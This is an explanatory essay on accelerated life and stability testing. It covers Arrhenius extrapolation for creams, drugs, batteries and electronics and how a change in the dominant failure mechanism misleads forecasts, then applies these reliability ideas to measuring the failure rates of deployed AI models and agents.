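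Flocculation looks more like a reaction, because pairs of droplets have to cross a barrier before they stick. A barrier of 25 kT at 20 °C is equivalent to 61 kJ/mol. If it stayed the same in the oven, three months at 40 °C would correspond to nearly ten months at 25 °C, or somewhat more because droplets also move faster in thinner liquid. But heat can also weaken the barrier. The activation energy in the equation then changes with temperature, and a tester who fits one value to all the temperatures will get a misleading answer.

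Coalescence meets the requirement for zero- or first-order behaviour when film rupture is the slow step, but Ostwald ripening, which follows a cube law, doesn't. This requirement matters less than whether the curve keeps the same shape at every temperature. BioPharm International cites work by Magari and colleagues on a laboratory analyser reagent whose degradation followed a second-degree polynomial. The pattern was the same at all the raised temperatures, the Arrhenius factor fitted, and real-time storage later confirmed the prediction.

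Two features of emulsions cause more serious problems. First, a lotion may cream, flocculate and ripen at the same time, and because each process responds differently to heat, a single activation energy can't describe them all. Second, some rates change abruptly with temperature. When a wax network melts, creaming speeds up sharply, so a line fitted to data from above the melting point doesn't predict the rate below it.

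### Two verdicts on heated emulsions

Zografi concluded from this in his 1982 review that there was no clear basis for extrapolating from accelerated studies of emulsions to ordinary storage, or for setting expiry dates from them. He thought heat was especially unlikely to predict the long-term stability of products containing waxes, polymers or colloidal solids such as clays, which include many commercial creams. He added that most of the literature on emulsion stability concerned simple liquid emulsions that bear little resemblance to these products.

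Zografi wrote that manufacturers still have to test a product at high temperatures if it may meet them in a lorry or a shop window. He also accepted that an emulsion which survives the heat is probably stable, and worried mainly that the test would reject good products. He may have been too confident in the emulsions that pass, because passing a stress test is reassuring only if the stress speeds up the kind of failure that matters in normal use. Heat hardly speeds up the process that ruins the thin lotion above, so the lotion could survive three months at 40 °C and still separate in its fifth month on the shelf.

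Zografi proposed instead to disturb the product as little as possible. A tester applies a very small mechanical stress to the finished cream, records over some minutes how far it deforms and how much it springs back, and repeats the measurement during storage. A structure of clumped droplets holds such a cream together, so a slow change in its springiness might give early warning of separation. Zografi hoped that formulators could extrapolate such changes to the end of shelf life, but acknowledged that the necessary studies had not yet been done.

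In one experiment, tests at raised temperatures predicted the long-term stability of water-in-oil emulsions at 4 °C with good accuracy. The researchers stabilised the emulsions with polyglycerol polyricinoleate (PGPR), an emulsifier made from castor oil. Of the four grades of PGPR they compared, triglycerol polyricinoleate-6 gave the most stable emulsion. They argued that the method should work for water-in-oil emulsions generally, provided the test temperature does not cross the phase inversion temperature.

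This success comes from a favourable case. A refrigerated product can be warmed by 20 °C and still be no hotter than an ordinary room. At an activation energy of 72 kJ/mol, going from 4 to 24 °C gives an acceleration factor of about 8 without reaching temperatures at which waxes melt or proteins unfold. A face cream stored at 25 °C would have to be heated to about 48 °C for the same factor. The type of emulsion may matter too. With the polyethylene oxide emulsifiers common in lotions, heating moves a water-in-oil emulsion away from its inversion temperature and an oil-in-water emulsion towards it. Most lotions are oil-in-water, so they lack this possible advantage, though the comparison is only suggestive because PGPR belongs to another chemical family.

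Heating a sample can correctly predict separation but mispredict how fast the product releases its contents. In the same experiment, the researchers dissolved glucose and a much larger molecule, polyethylene glycol, in the water droplets to see how fast each escaped. After heating, the emulsion released glucose significantly more slowly, but its release of polyethylene glycol did not slow in this way.

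### The evidence from drugs

Drug manufacturers have argued about the same assumption with better data, because they can measure individual breakdown products. The FDA's 1985 guide allows accelerated tests to support a tentative expiry date, but discourages dates beyond three years based on accelerated data alone. It also rejects very hot, very short tests as a basis for very long expiry dates, because the drug may degrade by a different mechanism than it does at room temperature.

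Waterman disputes this. He points to predictive models that have proved reliable with data from temperatures as high as 90 °C, and argues that apparent changes of mechanism usually aren't real. A drug may break down into several products, each by its own reaction with its own activation energy. Heat speeds up some reactions more than others, so the mixture of products in a hot sample looks quite different from the mixture in a cool one. But each product follows its own Arrhenius line, so a chemist can predict each correctly by tracking them separately, just as NIST advises sorting failures by type.

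On this account, a true change of mechanism needs two competing routes to the same breakdown product. For instance, water might split a molecule both with and without a catalyst. Waterman considers this rare, but simulates pairs of routes to estimate how much harm it would do. He draws their activation energies from a published distribution for drug-like molecules in solution, with a mean of 99 kJ/mol and a standard deviation of 29. In about a quarter of the pairs, the route that dominates at high temperature has an activation energy at least 29 kJ/mol above the other's.

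Waterman then calculates the effect of a gap of exactly 29 kJ/mol, assuming that the two routes are equally fast at 56 °C and that the tester measures rates at 50, 60, 70 and 80 °C. The straight line predicts a shelf life of 4.14 years at 25 °C, which is 27% longer than the true figure of 3.26 years. But manufacturers set shelf life from the 95% confidence limit, which is 3.25 years if the measurement error is 10%. He concludes from this that the chance of a practical error is below 25% even when the mechanism changes.

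The calculation is useful, but less reassuring than the conclusion. The confidence limit gives a safe shelf life only because the measurements are noisy. More precise measurements would make the forecast worse. Halving the error to 5% would roughly halve the margin, and the manufacturer would then set a shelf life of about 3.7 years for a product that lasts 3.26.

The 25% also looks low. When two routes run side by side, the one with the higher activation energy gains on the other as the temperature rises, so if one takes over in the oven, it is that one. Waterman's figure counts gaps in only one direction, but two activation energies drawn from his distribution differ by at least 29 kJ/mol, in either direction, nearly half the time. Not all of those cases would lead to a bad forecast, since the changeover may fall outside the range of the test. Still, his case rests mainly on the claim that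 such changes are rare, which he supports with chemical reasoning and the record of predictive models rather than a count of products in which the mechanism did or didn't change.

### How far the drug results apply to emulsions

Waterman's argument applies best to chemical failures inside an emulsion, such as an oil going rancid or a vitamin losing its strength. A chemist can measure the breakdown product, fit a line to the measurements and ignore everything else. The emulsion's structure can still interfere, because heat may move an ingredient from the water into the oil, where it reacts at a different speed.

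The argument applies poorly to separation. An oil layer can have several causes, and its thickness does not show which one produced it, whereas a chemist can measure separate breakdown products. Waterman considers phase changes a greater danger than changes of mechanism. His examples are a drug that crystallises, an ingredient that melts, molecules that clump together in solution and a frozen solution that thaws. In a cream, wax melts and proteins clump at the temperatures of an ordinary oven test. Waterman and Zografi therefore disagree less about emulsions than their conclusions suggest.

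Waterman also describes how heat can hide a failure. A drug may turn into a harmful product that then breaks down. If the second step speeds up more with heat than the first, the harmful product disappears from hot samples as fast as it forms, and the test shows nothing wrong. At room temperature, the product slowly builds up until it ends the drug's shelf life. Waterman thinks a careful analyst can often spot the second step from the shape of the high-temperature data.

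### What regulators accept

Guidance for medicines has moved towards models but remains cautious. The International Council for Harmonisation (ICH), through which drug regulators and manufacturers agree common standards, has merged its stability guidelines into a single document, Q1. It published the final version on 26 November 2026, with several changes from the April 2025 draft, according to *ICH adopts Q1 guideline on stability testing* (2026) from the Regulatory Affairs Professionals Society.

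The standard method in the draft, which the FDA released as *Q1 Stability Testing of Drug Substances and Drug Products* (2025), uses heated samples only to help decide how far the manufacturer may extend the trend seen at room temperature. It never multiplies by an acceleration factor. For a chemically synthesised drug kept at room temperature, the manufacturer collects long-term data at the storage temperature and accelerated data, typically from six months at 40 °C. If neither shows much change, the proposed shelf life can be up to twice the period that the long-term data cover, but no more than 12 months beyond it. By the 72 kJ/mol rule, six months at 40 °C would justify two years without any long-term data.

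If a cream or other semi-solid medicine separates at the accelerated condition, the draft calls for a further test at an intermediate temperature. If the product passes, the draft allows a smaller extension of at most six months. If the product changes significantly at both temperatures, the draft generally rules out any extrapolation. It excuses two kinds of failure if nothing else has changed significantly. A suppository designed to melt at 37 °C is allowed to soften at 40 °C if the manufacturer has clearly demonstrated its melting point. A gelatine capsule or gel-coated tablet is allowed to fail its dissolution test if the cause is unequivocally cross-linking, in which the gelatine's molecules bond to one another. The same reasoning would excuse a lotion whose wax melts in the oven, if the manufacturer could show that melting alone caused the failure.

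For well-understood products, an annex to the draft allows more ambitious models, which the manufacturer must verify with real-time data. According to the draft, long-term data can confirm the assumed pattern of change only for the period they cover, so no extrapolation beyond that period can be checked this way.

Cosmetics manufacturers have more freedom. ISO accepts both real-time monitoring of an emulsion and prediction from physical quantities related to its stability. The industry's 2004 guidelines leave each company to design a reasonable and efficient programme. Cosmetics & Toiletries columnist Johann Wiechers complained that this lets a company do almost whatever it wants, with the market as the only check.

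A manufacturer with an older product of known shelf life can do without the activation energy. BioPharm International recommends this when a product fails most of the conditions for the Arrhenius equation. The tester heats the new product and the old one side by side at several temperatures. If the two deteriorate in the same way at each temperature, the tester infers that they will also keep equally well in storage. The tester can be more confident of this the closer the test comes to the storage temperature. The method is attractive for a lotion because heat that melts the wax in one product will melt it in the other. But the tester must assume that the two products belong to the same family and fail by the same process, and a new emulsifier could make that false.

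## How higher stress changes which failure mechanism dominates

Two processes can damage a product at the same time, and heat usually speeds up one more than the other. Suppose the vitamin in a face cream breaks down in two ways: oxygen attacks some of it, and water splits some of it. The cream fails when it has lost a tenth of its vitamin, whichever reaction caused the loss. If both reactions run at a steady pace and obey the Arrhenius equation, the vitamin disappears at the sum of their rates:

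k = A<sub>1</sub> exp(−E<sub>1</sub> ÷ RT) + A<sub>2</sub> exp(−E<sub>2</sub> ÷ RT)

E<sub>1</sub> and A<sub>1</sub> belong to the oxygen reaction, and E<sub>2</sub> and A<sub>2</sub> to the water reaction. Escobar and Meeker point out that the Arrhenius equation doesn't describe the total rate when the activation energies differ, even if it describes each reaction perfectly.

### The crossover temperature

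The reactions are equally fast at the temperature where the two terms are equal. Taking the logarithm of each term and solving for T gives the crossover:

T<sub>x</sub> = (E<sub>2</sub> − E<sub>1</sub>) ÷ [R × (ln A<sub>2</sub> − ln A<sub>1</sub>)]

The reaction with the lower activation energy dominates below the crossover temperature, and the other reaction dominates above it. The rates cross only if the reaction with the higher activation energy also has the larger pre-exponential factor, A. Otherwise that reaction is slower at every temperature.

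If the oxygen reaction has an activation energy of 60 kJ/mol and the water reaction 120 kJ/mol, and the two are equally fast at 35 °C, then by the formula ln A must be 23.4 higher for the water reaction, which makes its A about 15 billion times larger. If a new recipe halved the speed of the water reaction at every temperature, the crossover temperature would rise from 35 to 44 °C. A test at 40 °C would then measure mainly the oxygen reaction instead of mainly the water reaction, as it did with the old recipe.

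### What hot samples predict

In this example, the oxygen reaction does 69% of the damage at 25 °C, 25% at 50 °C and 15% at 60 °C. Suppose the cream lasts 30 days at 50 °C and just under 9 days at 60 °C in testing. A straight line through those two results has a slope of 108 kJ/mol and predicts a life of 879 days at 25 °C. That is about 1.7 times the actual life of 532 days, because the water reaction is so fast in the oven that it hides the effect of the oxygen reaction, which does most of the damage on the shelf.

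The table gives the forecasts for the same cream from other pairs of temperatures.

| Test temperatures | Time to failure at each | Fitted activation energy | Forecast life at 25 °C | Forecast ÷ true life |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 and 40 °C | 309 and 99 days | 90 kJ/mol | 562 days | 1.06 |
| 50 and 60 °C | 30 and 9 days | 108 kJ/mol | 879 days | 1.7 |
| 70 and 80 °C | 2.7 days and 21 hours | 116 kJ/mol | 1,267 days | 2.4 |

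The tester has to choose between speed and accuracy, because testing at the pair of temperatures that gives a nearly correct forecast takes ten months, more than half the life of the product.

When two Arrhenius processes add together like this, extrapolating from hot tests always overestimates the life. On a plot of the logarithm of the rate against 1 ÷ T, the total follows a steep line at high temperatures and bends onto a shallower one at low temperatures. A straight line through the high-temperature results misses the bend, so it predicts too slow a rate at low temperatures. For this cream at 25 °C, however hot the test, the forecast cannot exceed about 3.2 times the true life, which is what a tester would predict by ignoring the oxygen reaction. The error grows as the storage temperature falls further below the crossover. If shops kept the cream in a refrigerator at 4 °C, the line through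 the results at 50 and 60 °C would overstate its life more than fivefold.

### When the forecast is too short

Some failures require two steps in sequence, such as water soaking through a seal and then corroding the metal behind it. The slower step determines how long the product lasts. Heat speeds up the step with the higher activation energy more, so the other step becomes the slower one in the oven. The tester therefore measures the step that is less sensitive to temperature and predicts too short a life at room temperature, where the more sensitive step is slower. This error may lead a manufacturer to discard a good product or print too early an expiry date, but customers won't have a product that fails earlier than predicted.

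A threshold such as melting can make the predicted life too long or too short, depending on the test temperatures. Suppose a lotion fails by a single process with an activation energy of 60 kJ/mol, and this process runs ten times as fast above 45 °C, where the lotion's wax melts. Tests at 50 and 60 °C are both above the melting point, so they give the right slope, but every rate is ten times too high. The predicted shelf life is then a tenth of the true one, because the wax melts in the tests but not in use.

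If the tester uses 40 and 50 °C instead, the wax is solid at the lower temperature and liquid at the higher one. The rate jumps between the two, which looks like extreme sensitivity to heat. A line fitted to these rates gives an activation energy of 254 kJ/mol and predicts a life at 25 °C that is more than 40 times too long. The tester should be suspicious of a value that high, since the cosmetics trade's rules of thumb imply 53 to 74 kJ/mol. If the jump were smaller, the activation energy would be more believable, but the forecast would still be bad.

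Something similar happened when engineers tested plastic insulation for powerful electromagnets, with voltage as the stress. They applied electric fields of 100 to 361 kilovolts per millimetre to predict how long the insulation would last at 50. Escobar and Meeker report that life fell along a nearly straight line on logarithmic scales at the four lower levels, but that a new failure mode appeared at the highest. Insulation engineers told them that heat had probably built up in the material at that level, and that this effect was not important at the lower voltages. The final analysis left out the highest level. Meeker (2016), in *Reliability Data Analysis Experiences*, warns that overlooking a new failure mode leads to overly optimistic conclusions. The extra failures at the highest stress make the line steeper, and a steeper line predicts a longer life at low stress.

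### Lithium-ion cells

Heat slows lithium plating, one of the mechanisms that age lithium-ion batteries. When a cell charges, lithium ions move into a graphite electrode, but in plating some of the lithium settles on the graphite's surface as metal instead. Plating is the main cause of ageing below about 25 °C. Above that temperature, the main cause is the growth of the solid electrolyte interface, a layer that forms where the graphite meets the electrolyte (the liquid that carries the ions) and uses up lithium. The owner sees the same failure mode in both cases, a battery that holds less charge.

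A manufacturer who tests cells at 45 °C to predict how they will last in a cold country is studying the wrong process. Its engineers may measure the growth of the surface layer accurately, but plating slows as the cell warms, so the acceleration factor from the oven does not apply to it. They have to cool the cells to accelerate plating. Testers also rarely heat cells above about 60 °C, because the electrolyte is unstable beyond that.

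In one experiment, engineers repeatedly charged and discharged eight battery cells at each of four temperatures (10, 25, 45 and 60 °C) and measured their capacity every 50 cycles. At 60 °C the cells lost capacity gradually for about 250 cycles, then very quickly, and began to differ widely from one another. The engineers thought the dominant failure mechanism might have changed at that point. If so, a test held at one temperature can start with the right mechanism and end with a different one, and a tester who stops early will not see the change.

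The logarithm of the capacity loss did not fall on a straight line against 1 ÷ T after either 250 or 400 cycles. But a straight line fitted to the 250-cycle data still had an R² of 0.95 (1 is a perfect fit), which many people would accept without looking at the plot.

### Pitfalls in practice

*Pitfalls of accelerated testing* (Meeker and Escobar, 1998) warns that predictions by extrapolation raise serious concerns and that accelerated testing has many dangerous pitfalls. A masked failure mechanism is among the hardest to notice, because the test can look like a complete success.

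Meeker describes two expensive cases of products that did well in testing but badly in service. General Electric designed a cheaper refrigerator compressor in the 1980s and stopped its accelerated tests after a year without a failure. By 1987, more than a million compressors were in service. The first failed after a year and a half, and nearly all would have failed early. Replacing them cost more than $450 million. In 1972, AT&T introduced a new lead-acid battery with a predicted life of 70 years, based on an accelerated test, and installed hundreds of thousands. Problems began in 1978, and a large proportion needed replacing. A masked failure mechanism would explain such results, but so would too short a test or too high an acceleration factor.

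Meeker, Sarakakis and Gerokostopoulos published a longer list of pitfalls in 2013. One is trying to predict a product's life from HALT, which pushes the product until it breaks to find its weak points. In *A Statistical Perspective on Highly Accelerated Testing*, Thomas examines an extreme version in which an engineer puts a few units, often from a pre-production batch, under a single very high stress. If none or very few fail, some people claim the test has demonstrated a certain reliability in normal use. Thomas notes that this claim depends on assumptions about how the chance of failure changes with stress.

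The face cream shows how much those assumptions matter. Going from 25 to 60 °C speeds up the water reaction 162 times but the oxygen reaction only 13 times. Suppose a similar product survives 30 days at 60 °C. This would correspond to more than 13 years on the shelf if only the water reaction could spoil it, but about a year if only the oxygen reaction could. The test result is the same in both cases, so the tester has to know the mechanism from some other source.

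The list also includes extreme extrapolation. Meeker gives the example of a new electronic device that had to work at 100 °C. Engineers tested 50 devices at each of five temperatures from 150 to 300 °C, and saw failures only at 250 and 300 °C. On the Arrhenius scale, the distance from 250 down to 100 °C is 4.6 times the distance between the two temperatures that produced failures. A 20% error in the ratio of lifetimes at 250 and 300 °C would therefore make the forecast for 100 °C wrong by a factor of 2.3. This calculation assumes that the failure mechanism stays the same between 250 and 100 °C.

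The choice of equation can matter even more. Escobar and Meeker describe tests of metal springs in which the engineers wanted to estimate the number of cycles by which a tenth of the springs would fail. One plausible equation relating load to life gave 900 million cycles, and another gave 84 million. The first fit the data better, but the data could not rule out the second. The engineers' experience with similar materials also supported the first, but Escobar and Meeker suggest that a cautious designer could still use the second.

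Meeker and colleagues also warn against misunderstanding how two stresses interact. In a case that Escobar and Meeker cite, analysts tested a product at high temperature and high electric current, and added a term to their equation that let each stress change the effect of the other. The new equation fitted the test data better, but it predicted that the product would fail sooner in ordinary use than in the test. That prediction was absurd enough to reveal the mistake, but a milder error might have gone unnoticed.

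Testers who speed up use instead of raising the stress may ignore the effect of idle time. A product may deteriorate while it stands unused, and a continuous test misses this. Some photocopier parts last for more copies when the machine prints faster, so a rapid test would overstate how many copies they would last in an ordinary office.

Meeker and colleagues list testing whole systems as another pitfall. A complete machine has many parts and many ways to fail, and Meeker notes that testers can usually accelerate it less than a single component or material. The remaining pitfalls concern how testers plan and analyse a test: putting the same number of units at every stress level, collecting too little information about when units fail, and making the test or the analysis needlessly complicated.

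### Checks on the mechanism

The simplest check is to test at three or more temperatures and see whether the results fall on a straight Arrhenius line, as any two points will. Even with three, the bend can be very slight. If the tester heats the face cream to 40, 50 and 60 °C, the rate at 50 °C is only 4% below a line joining the other two points. A 10% measurement error would easily hide that, yet the best line through all three points overstates the life at 25 °C by 41%. If the crossover were far below all the test temperatures, the results would show almost no bend.

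Engineers who see a bend may not believe it. Escobar and Meeker quote Wayne Nelson, who wrote in his 1990 textbook that for motor insulation and some other applications, "the data are suspect rather than the relationship" when the Arrhenius equation does not fit. This is sensible where decades of experience support the equation, but for a new product the bend may be the only warning that the dominant failure mechanism changes with stress.

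Testers can also calculate the acceleration factor at several points during the test. A maker of portable devices stored button batteries at 23 and 60 °C. It calculated a factor of 21 by comparing the loss over the first two years at 23 °C with the loss over the first 40 days at 60 °C. The same calculation for years three to five at 23 °C and days 60 to 100 at 60 °C gives a factor of 16. If a single mechanism caused the loss and heat only sped it up, the factor should not change. But this comparison required storing batteries at 23 °C for five years, the delay that accelerated testing is meant to avoid.

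### The shape of the failure times

Engineers can also check whether the probability plots for different stress levels are parallel. A steeper plot means a narrower spread of failure times. Engineers often fit a Weibull distribution, whose shape parameter is above 1 if units become more likely to fail as they age and below 1 if they become less likely to.

Meeker says that a change in the slope of such a plot often indicates a different failure mode, and gives the example of 2,256 jet-engine air systems that had begun to fail unexpectedly in service. The plot for these systems changed slope, and the next step was to plot those from one base separately from the rest. A change in slope can give an engineer reason to look for another cause, but it doesn't identify that cause.

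This check can miss a change of mechanism when two mechanisms produce failure times with a similar spread. It can also raise false alarms when random variation on a plot looks like a change. Meeker simulated samples of 10, 20 and 40 from a single normal distribution to warn against reading too much into such variation. In metal fatigue, the spread usually narrows as stress rises, so engineers include this in the model. Escobar and Meeker warn that assuming a constant spread in this case can overestimate life at low stress.

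### Opening the failed units

Examining failed units is the most direct check, and the only one that identifies the failure mechanism. An engineer who finds melted plastic in a part that never gets hot in service knows that the test stress was too high.

Failed units show only the mechanisms that had time to cause a failure. A hypothetical lamp can fail in two ways, with rates that respond to heat exactly as the two reactions in the face cream do. At 25 °C the mechanism with the lower activation energy causes 69% of failures. At 60 °C it causes 15%, so an engineer who examines 20 failed lamps can expect to find about three examples and has a 4% chance of finding none. At 80 °C the expected number is one, and the chance of finding none is 37%. The engineer could therefore identify the cause of all 20 failures correctly and still miss the main cause of failure in customers' homes.

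### Analysing each mechanism separately

Once engineers know what caused each failure, they can fit a separate line for each mechanism, as NIST advises. When they study one mechanism, they treat a unit that failed from another as removed from the test at that moment, since it might have failed from the first one later. They then combine the separate forecasts for ordinary use. In the face cream example, this removes the error completely if a chemist can measure the products of the two reactions separately.

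Meeker recommends analyzing the mechanisms separately when they have very different Weibull shapes, or when a manufacturer wants to know what it would gain by eliminating one. He gives the example of 30 devices that were failing in the field sooner than expected. Electrical surges had destroyed 15 and wear 7. A single Weibull curve fitted to all the failures has a shape parameter of 0.93, which suggests that devices become slightly less likely to fail as they age, so someone who saw only that number might conclude that wear was not a problem.

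Separate analysis can't forecast a mechanism that caused no failures in the test, because there are no failures to fit a line to. It also usually assumes that the mechanisms do not affect one another. Shi, Truong-Ba and colleagues (2026), in *Gamma Process Degradation Modeling and Performance-Driven Opportunistic Maintenance Optimization*, use this approach for LED lights. They model the gradual dimming of the light source separately from the sudden failure of the driver, its power supply circuit, and assume that the two are statistically independent. That assumption could fail in a badly ventilated fitting, where trapped heat might harm both at once. To predict dimming at ordinary temperatures, Shi and colleagues also assume that its mechanism is the same in the test as in service. Engineers still need this assumption when they separate the mechanisms, though it is then more plausible for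 each one.

### Testing some units near use conditions

The last check is to keep some units at or near the conditions of ordinary use. Escobar and Meeker describe a test of an electronic device meant to operate at 10 °C. The engineers tested 30 devices at that temperature, 100 at 40 °C, 20 at 60 °C and 15 at 80 °C. Only a tenth of the devices at 40 °C failed, compared with 14 of the 15 at 80 °C. Dividing the devices equally among the temperatures would have produced more failures in total, but fewer at the temperatures closest to ordinary use.

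None of the 30 devices at 10 °C failed, but this is weaker evidence of reliability than it seems. If 9% of all such devices were going to fail within the test period, a sample of 30 would still contain no failures about 6% of the time. A failure would have been much more informative, especially one with a cause the engineers had not seen in the heated devices.

Measuring gradual damage gives an answer sooner than waiting for failures. In the face cream example, the forecast of 879 days implies that a jar kept at 25 °C will have lost 2.0% of its vitamin after six months, but the true loss will be 3.4%. A laboratory that can measure the vitamin to within half a percentage point would notice the difference a year before the first jar fails. This works because the vitamin disappears steadily from the first day. For a product like the GE compressors, which gave no trouble in service for a year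 and a half, a check at six months helps only if the engineers know which kind of wear to measure.

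## What stress, time and failure mean for a deployed AI model

A language model with fixed weights does not age the way a physical product does. The weights are the numbers a model learns in training that determine its probabilities for the next token, and a stored copy is the same after two years as on the day of release. Hong, Lian and colleagues (2021) therefore suggest in *Statistical Perspectives on Reliability of Artificial Intelligence Systems* that accelerated ageing may not apply to software.

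Time in service still matters, because a rare failure gets more chances to occur as queries accumulate. The model and its surroundings also change. Users bring new kinds of request, companies connect new tools, stored notes from earlier conversations build up, and the developer may release a newer version under the same name. Pan, Hong and Xie (2026), in *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems*, warn that evidence of reliability goes out of date when the model, its documents or its tools change. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, recommend repeating tests over time for the same reason. They study agents, which are models that carry out tasks with software tools, and an agent may get worse unnoticed as conditions become less like those in the tests.

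### Counting trials instead of months

Hong and colleagues suggest measuring an algorithm's "time" by the number of calls to it, and a self-driving car's by the miles it has driven. The choice of measure can change which system looks more reliable. Pan and colleagues analysed disengagements, the occasions when a car left autonomous mode, on California roads between December 2017 and November 2019. Waymo's cars had 224 disengagements and Zoox's had 58, but Zoox's cars disengaged about seven times as often per mile. Reports of chatbot failures rarely include the number of conversations that went well, so readers can't calculate a failure rate from them.

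Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *A Hierarchical Imprecise Probability Approach to Reliability Assessment of Large Language Models*, define reliability as the probability of failure-free operation over a given number of future tasks. The tasks come from an operational profile, the mix that users actually bring. If each task fails with probability p, independently of the others, the chance that n tasks all succeed is (1 − p)<sup>n</sup>. The chance of at least one failure is therefore

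1 − (1 − p)<sup>n</sup>

If a model has a one-in-a-million chance of failing on each task, independently of the others, the chance of at least one failure in a million tasks is 63%. The average is one failure per million tasks, but some sets of a million contain two or three and others contain none. The chance of at least one failure is about 10% after 100,000 tasks and 95% after three million.

Testers have usually seen no failures in n trials and want to know how high the failure rate could still be. The usual answer is the failure rate p at which n trials would all succeed only 5% of the time. Solving (1 − p)<sup>n</sup> = 0.05 for p gives an upper bound of about 3 ÷ n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is close to −3. After a thousand trials without a failure, the rate could still be about 3 in 1,000. To show with 95% confidence that the rate is below one in a million, a tester needs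 three million failure-free trials. Even then, a service that handles a billion queries a day could still produce almost a thousand failures daily.

### Failures that come in clusters

Both formulas assume independent trials, but failures on similar inputs are not independent. Suppose a tester runs each of 1,000 prompts through a model ten times and gets 10,000 good answers. If all the answers were independent, the upper bound on the failure rate would be 3 in 10,000. If each prompt either always failed or never did, nine of every ten answers would add no information, and the bound would be 3 in 1,000. The right bound lies between the two.

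Repeated runs of AI agents tend to agree. Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, cites an analysis by Nguyen and Fithian of data from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. When METR ran an agent several times on one task, the runs all succeeded or all failed in 83% of cases. Independent runs would have agreed in about 60% of cases. Differences in difficulty between tasks can produce this agreement. Shared conditions can also produce it, such as a server problem that affects every run launched at the same moment, so Zhao also compares runs from different batches.

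Failures are likely to cluster in deployment too, because thousands of people may copy the same prompt from a website, or a company's program may repeatedly send the same faulty document. If failures average one in a million queries but always arrive in groups of 100, the chance of seeing any in a million queries is about 1%, compared with 63% if they were independent. A million queries without a failure would then be weak evidence that the failure rate is low.

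Clustering can also create false trends. Waymo's monthly disengagement counts varied about twice as much as independent events would have. Once Pan and colleagues allowed for this, they could not distinguish an apparent improvement in Waymo's disengagement rate from no change. They add that changes in the fleet or its routes could explain the extra variation.

Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues treat tasks as independent only when each starts in a fresh session, and they exclude agents whose memory or tools connect one task to another. For example, an agent that saves a wrong delivery address may repeat the mistake in every later order.

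### Deciding what counts as a failure

Pan and colleagues would count a correct answer as a failure if the reasoning behind it was unsound, and would count it as a success when a system detects that it lacks support for an answer and passes the question to a person. Many benchmarks score only the final answer, so a model's failure rate on them could be quite different from its rate under this definition.

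Grading errors matter more as failures become rarer. Suppose a model gives one bad answer in a million, and an automatic grader wrongly rejects one good answer in 1,000. Over a million answers, a tester would have to find the one real failure among about 1,000 false ones. Rabanser and colleagues kept only 26 of the 50 airline tasks in τ-bench, a set of simulated customer-service tasks, because other researchers had found errors in the rest, such as wrong answer keys.

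Failures of different severity need separate forecasts. Rabanser and colleagues leave safety violations out of their overall reliability score because an average could hide a rare catastrophe. In their tests, most violations were of low or moderate severity, and the most common kind was a wrong charge or refund, so a forecast that combined all violations would mostly predict billing errors.

### More use per day

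Hong and colleagues propose three kinds of acceleration for AI, and Pan and colleagues adopt them for agents. The simplest is to use the system more. A company can drive a test car 200 miles a day instead of 20, or send a chatbot a month's queries in an afternoon. Extrapolating from few trials to many works only if the chance of failure per trial stays the same.

The washing-machine test relies on the same assumption. Escobar and Meeker report that the assumption held approximately for electrical insulation. When engineers raised the frequency of the voltage from 60 to 412 hertz, the insulation failed about 6.9 times sooner, which matches the ratio of the frequencies. The assumption can be wrong for a toaster that has no time to cool between slices.

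A language model can have a similar problem. Servers process queries in groups, and the size of the group depends on how busy the server is. The size of the group slightly alters the arithmetic, which can change an answer even when the software always picks the most probable token. An agent with memory also needs a reset between tasks, much as the toaster needs to cool. Even a perfectly run fast test contains none of the new users, tools and documents that the model will encounter in the following months.

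### Harder or corrupted inputs

Testers can also make the inputs harder. Hong and colleagues suggest noisy data, deliberate attacks and, for face recognition, identical twins. Extrapolating from hard inputs to ordinary ones requires an acceleration factor. The extrapolation is valid only if hard inputs cause failures in the same way as ordinary inputs, but more often.

*ReliabilityBench* (Gupta, 2026) tested agents on 20 tasks such as booking flights and handling support tickets. With the requests in their original wording, agents running on Gemini 2.0 Flash succeeded in 96.9% of runs. After Gupta reworded the requests and added irrelevant details and mid-task corrections, the agents succeeded in 88.1%. Failures rose from about 5 in 160 runs to 19, an acceleration factor of 3.8. Five failures are too few for a precise estimate, so the true factor could plausibly be anywhere from 1.5 to 10.

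The factor of 3.8 also uses the tidy original requests as its baseline. Real users paraphrase, ramble and correct themselves, so Gupta's reworded requests may be closer to ordinary use. If so, the factor compares one test with another and is little help in predicting reliability in deployment.

### A faultier environment

The remaining kind of acceleration changes the conditions around the system. For Hong and colleagues, this means situations outside the training data. Pan and colleagues include bad weather for cars, and changed data formats or failing tools for agents. The test disturbs the system often, and the results are used to predict its reliability when disturbances are occasional. The prediction holds only if the disturbances are of the kinds that occur in service and the system recovers from each one as it would in service.

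High fault rates can break this condition by making faults coincide. Suppose an agent makes ten tool calls per task, and faults hit 20% of calls in the test but 1% in service. If the faults are independent, 70% of the test tasks with any fault have two or more, compared with under 5% in service. Failures that need two faults, such as a timeout followed by a failed retry, could dominate the test but rarely affect a customer, even though the agent is the same.

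Simulated environments add their own errors. Hong and colleagues cite a study by Fremont and colleagues that repeated simulated driving tests on a real track. Of the tests that were unsafe in simulation, 62.5% were also unsafe on the track, and 93.3% of the safe ones were also safe there.

A model that does well under one kind of stress may not do as well under another. Rabanser and colleagues tested 15 models with injected faults, altered data formats and reworded instructions. Most performed well with the faults and the new formats. Rewording the instructions caused more trouble, though the effect varied widely between models.

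### Why there is no Arrhenius equation for AI

Hong and colleagues call modelling the acceleration factor the key step and leave it to further work. Chemists can take this step with the Arrhenius equation because temperature is a single measurable quantity. The difficulty of a request isn't. Gupta labels the lighter rewording 0.1 and the heavier one 0.2, but the heavier level includes more kinds of change and isn't twice as harsh in any physical sense. Sampling temperature, a setting that flattens or sharpens a model's probabilities for the next token, does have a proper scale, but no established law connects it to the failure rate of whole answers.

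A chemist can also reuse an activation energy as long as the substance stays the same. But developers often retrain and replace their models, so an acceleration factor measured on one version may be wrong for the next.

The nearest thing to a rate law for agents treats the length of a task as the stress. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed that an agent has a constant chance of failing for each minute that a human would need for the task. This would follow if a task were a chain of small steps and one failed step ruined the whole. The chance of success on a task of t human minutes is then

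S(t) = 2<sup>−t ÷ h</sup>

where h, the half-life, is the task length at which the agent succeeds half the time. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best model in METR's 2025 study, h was 59 minutes. The formula predicts 80% success on tasks of 19 minutes, and METR's estimate was 15, which Ord considered within the margin of error.

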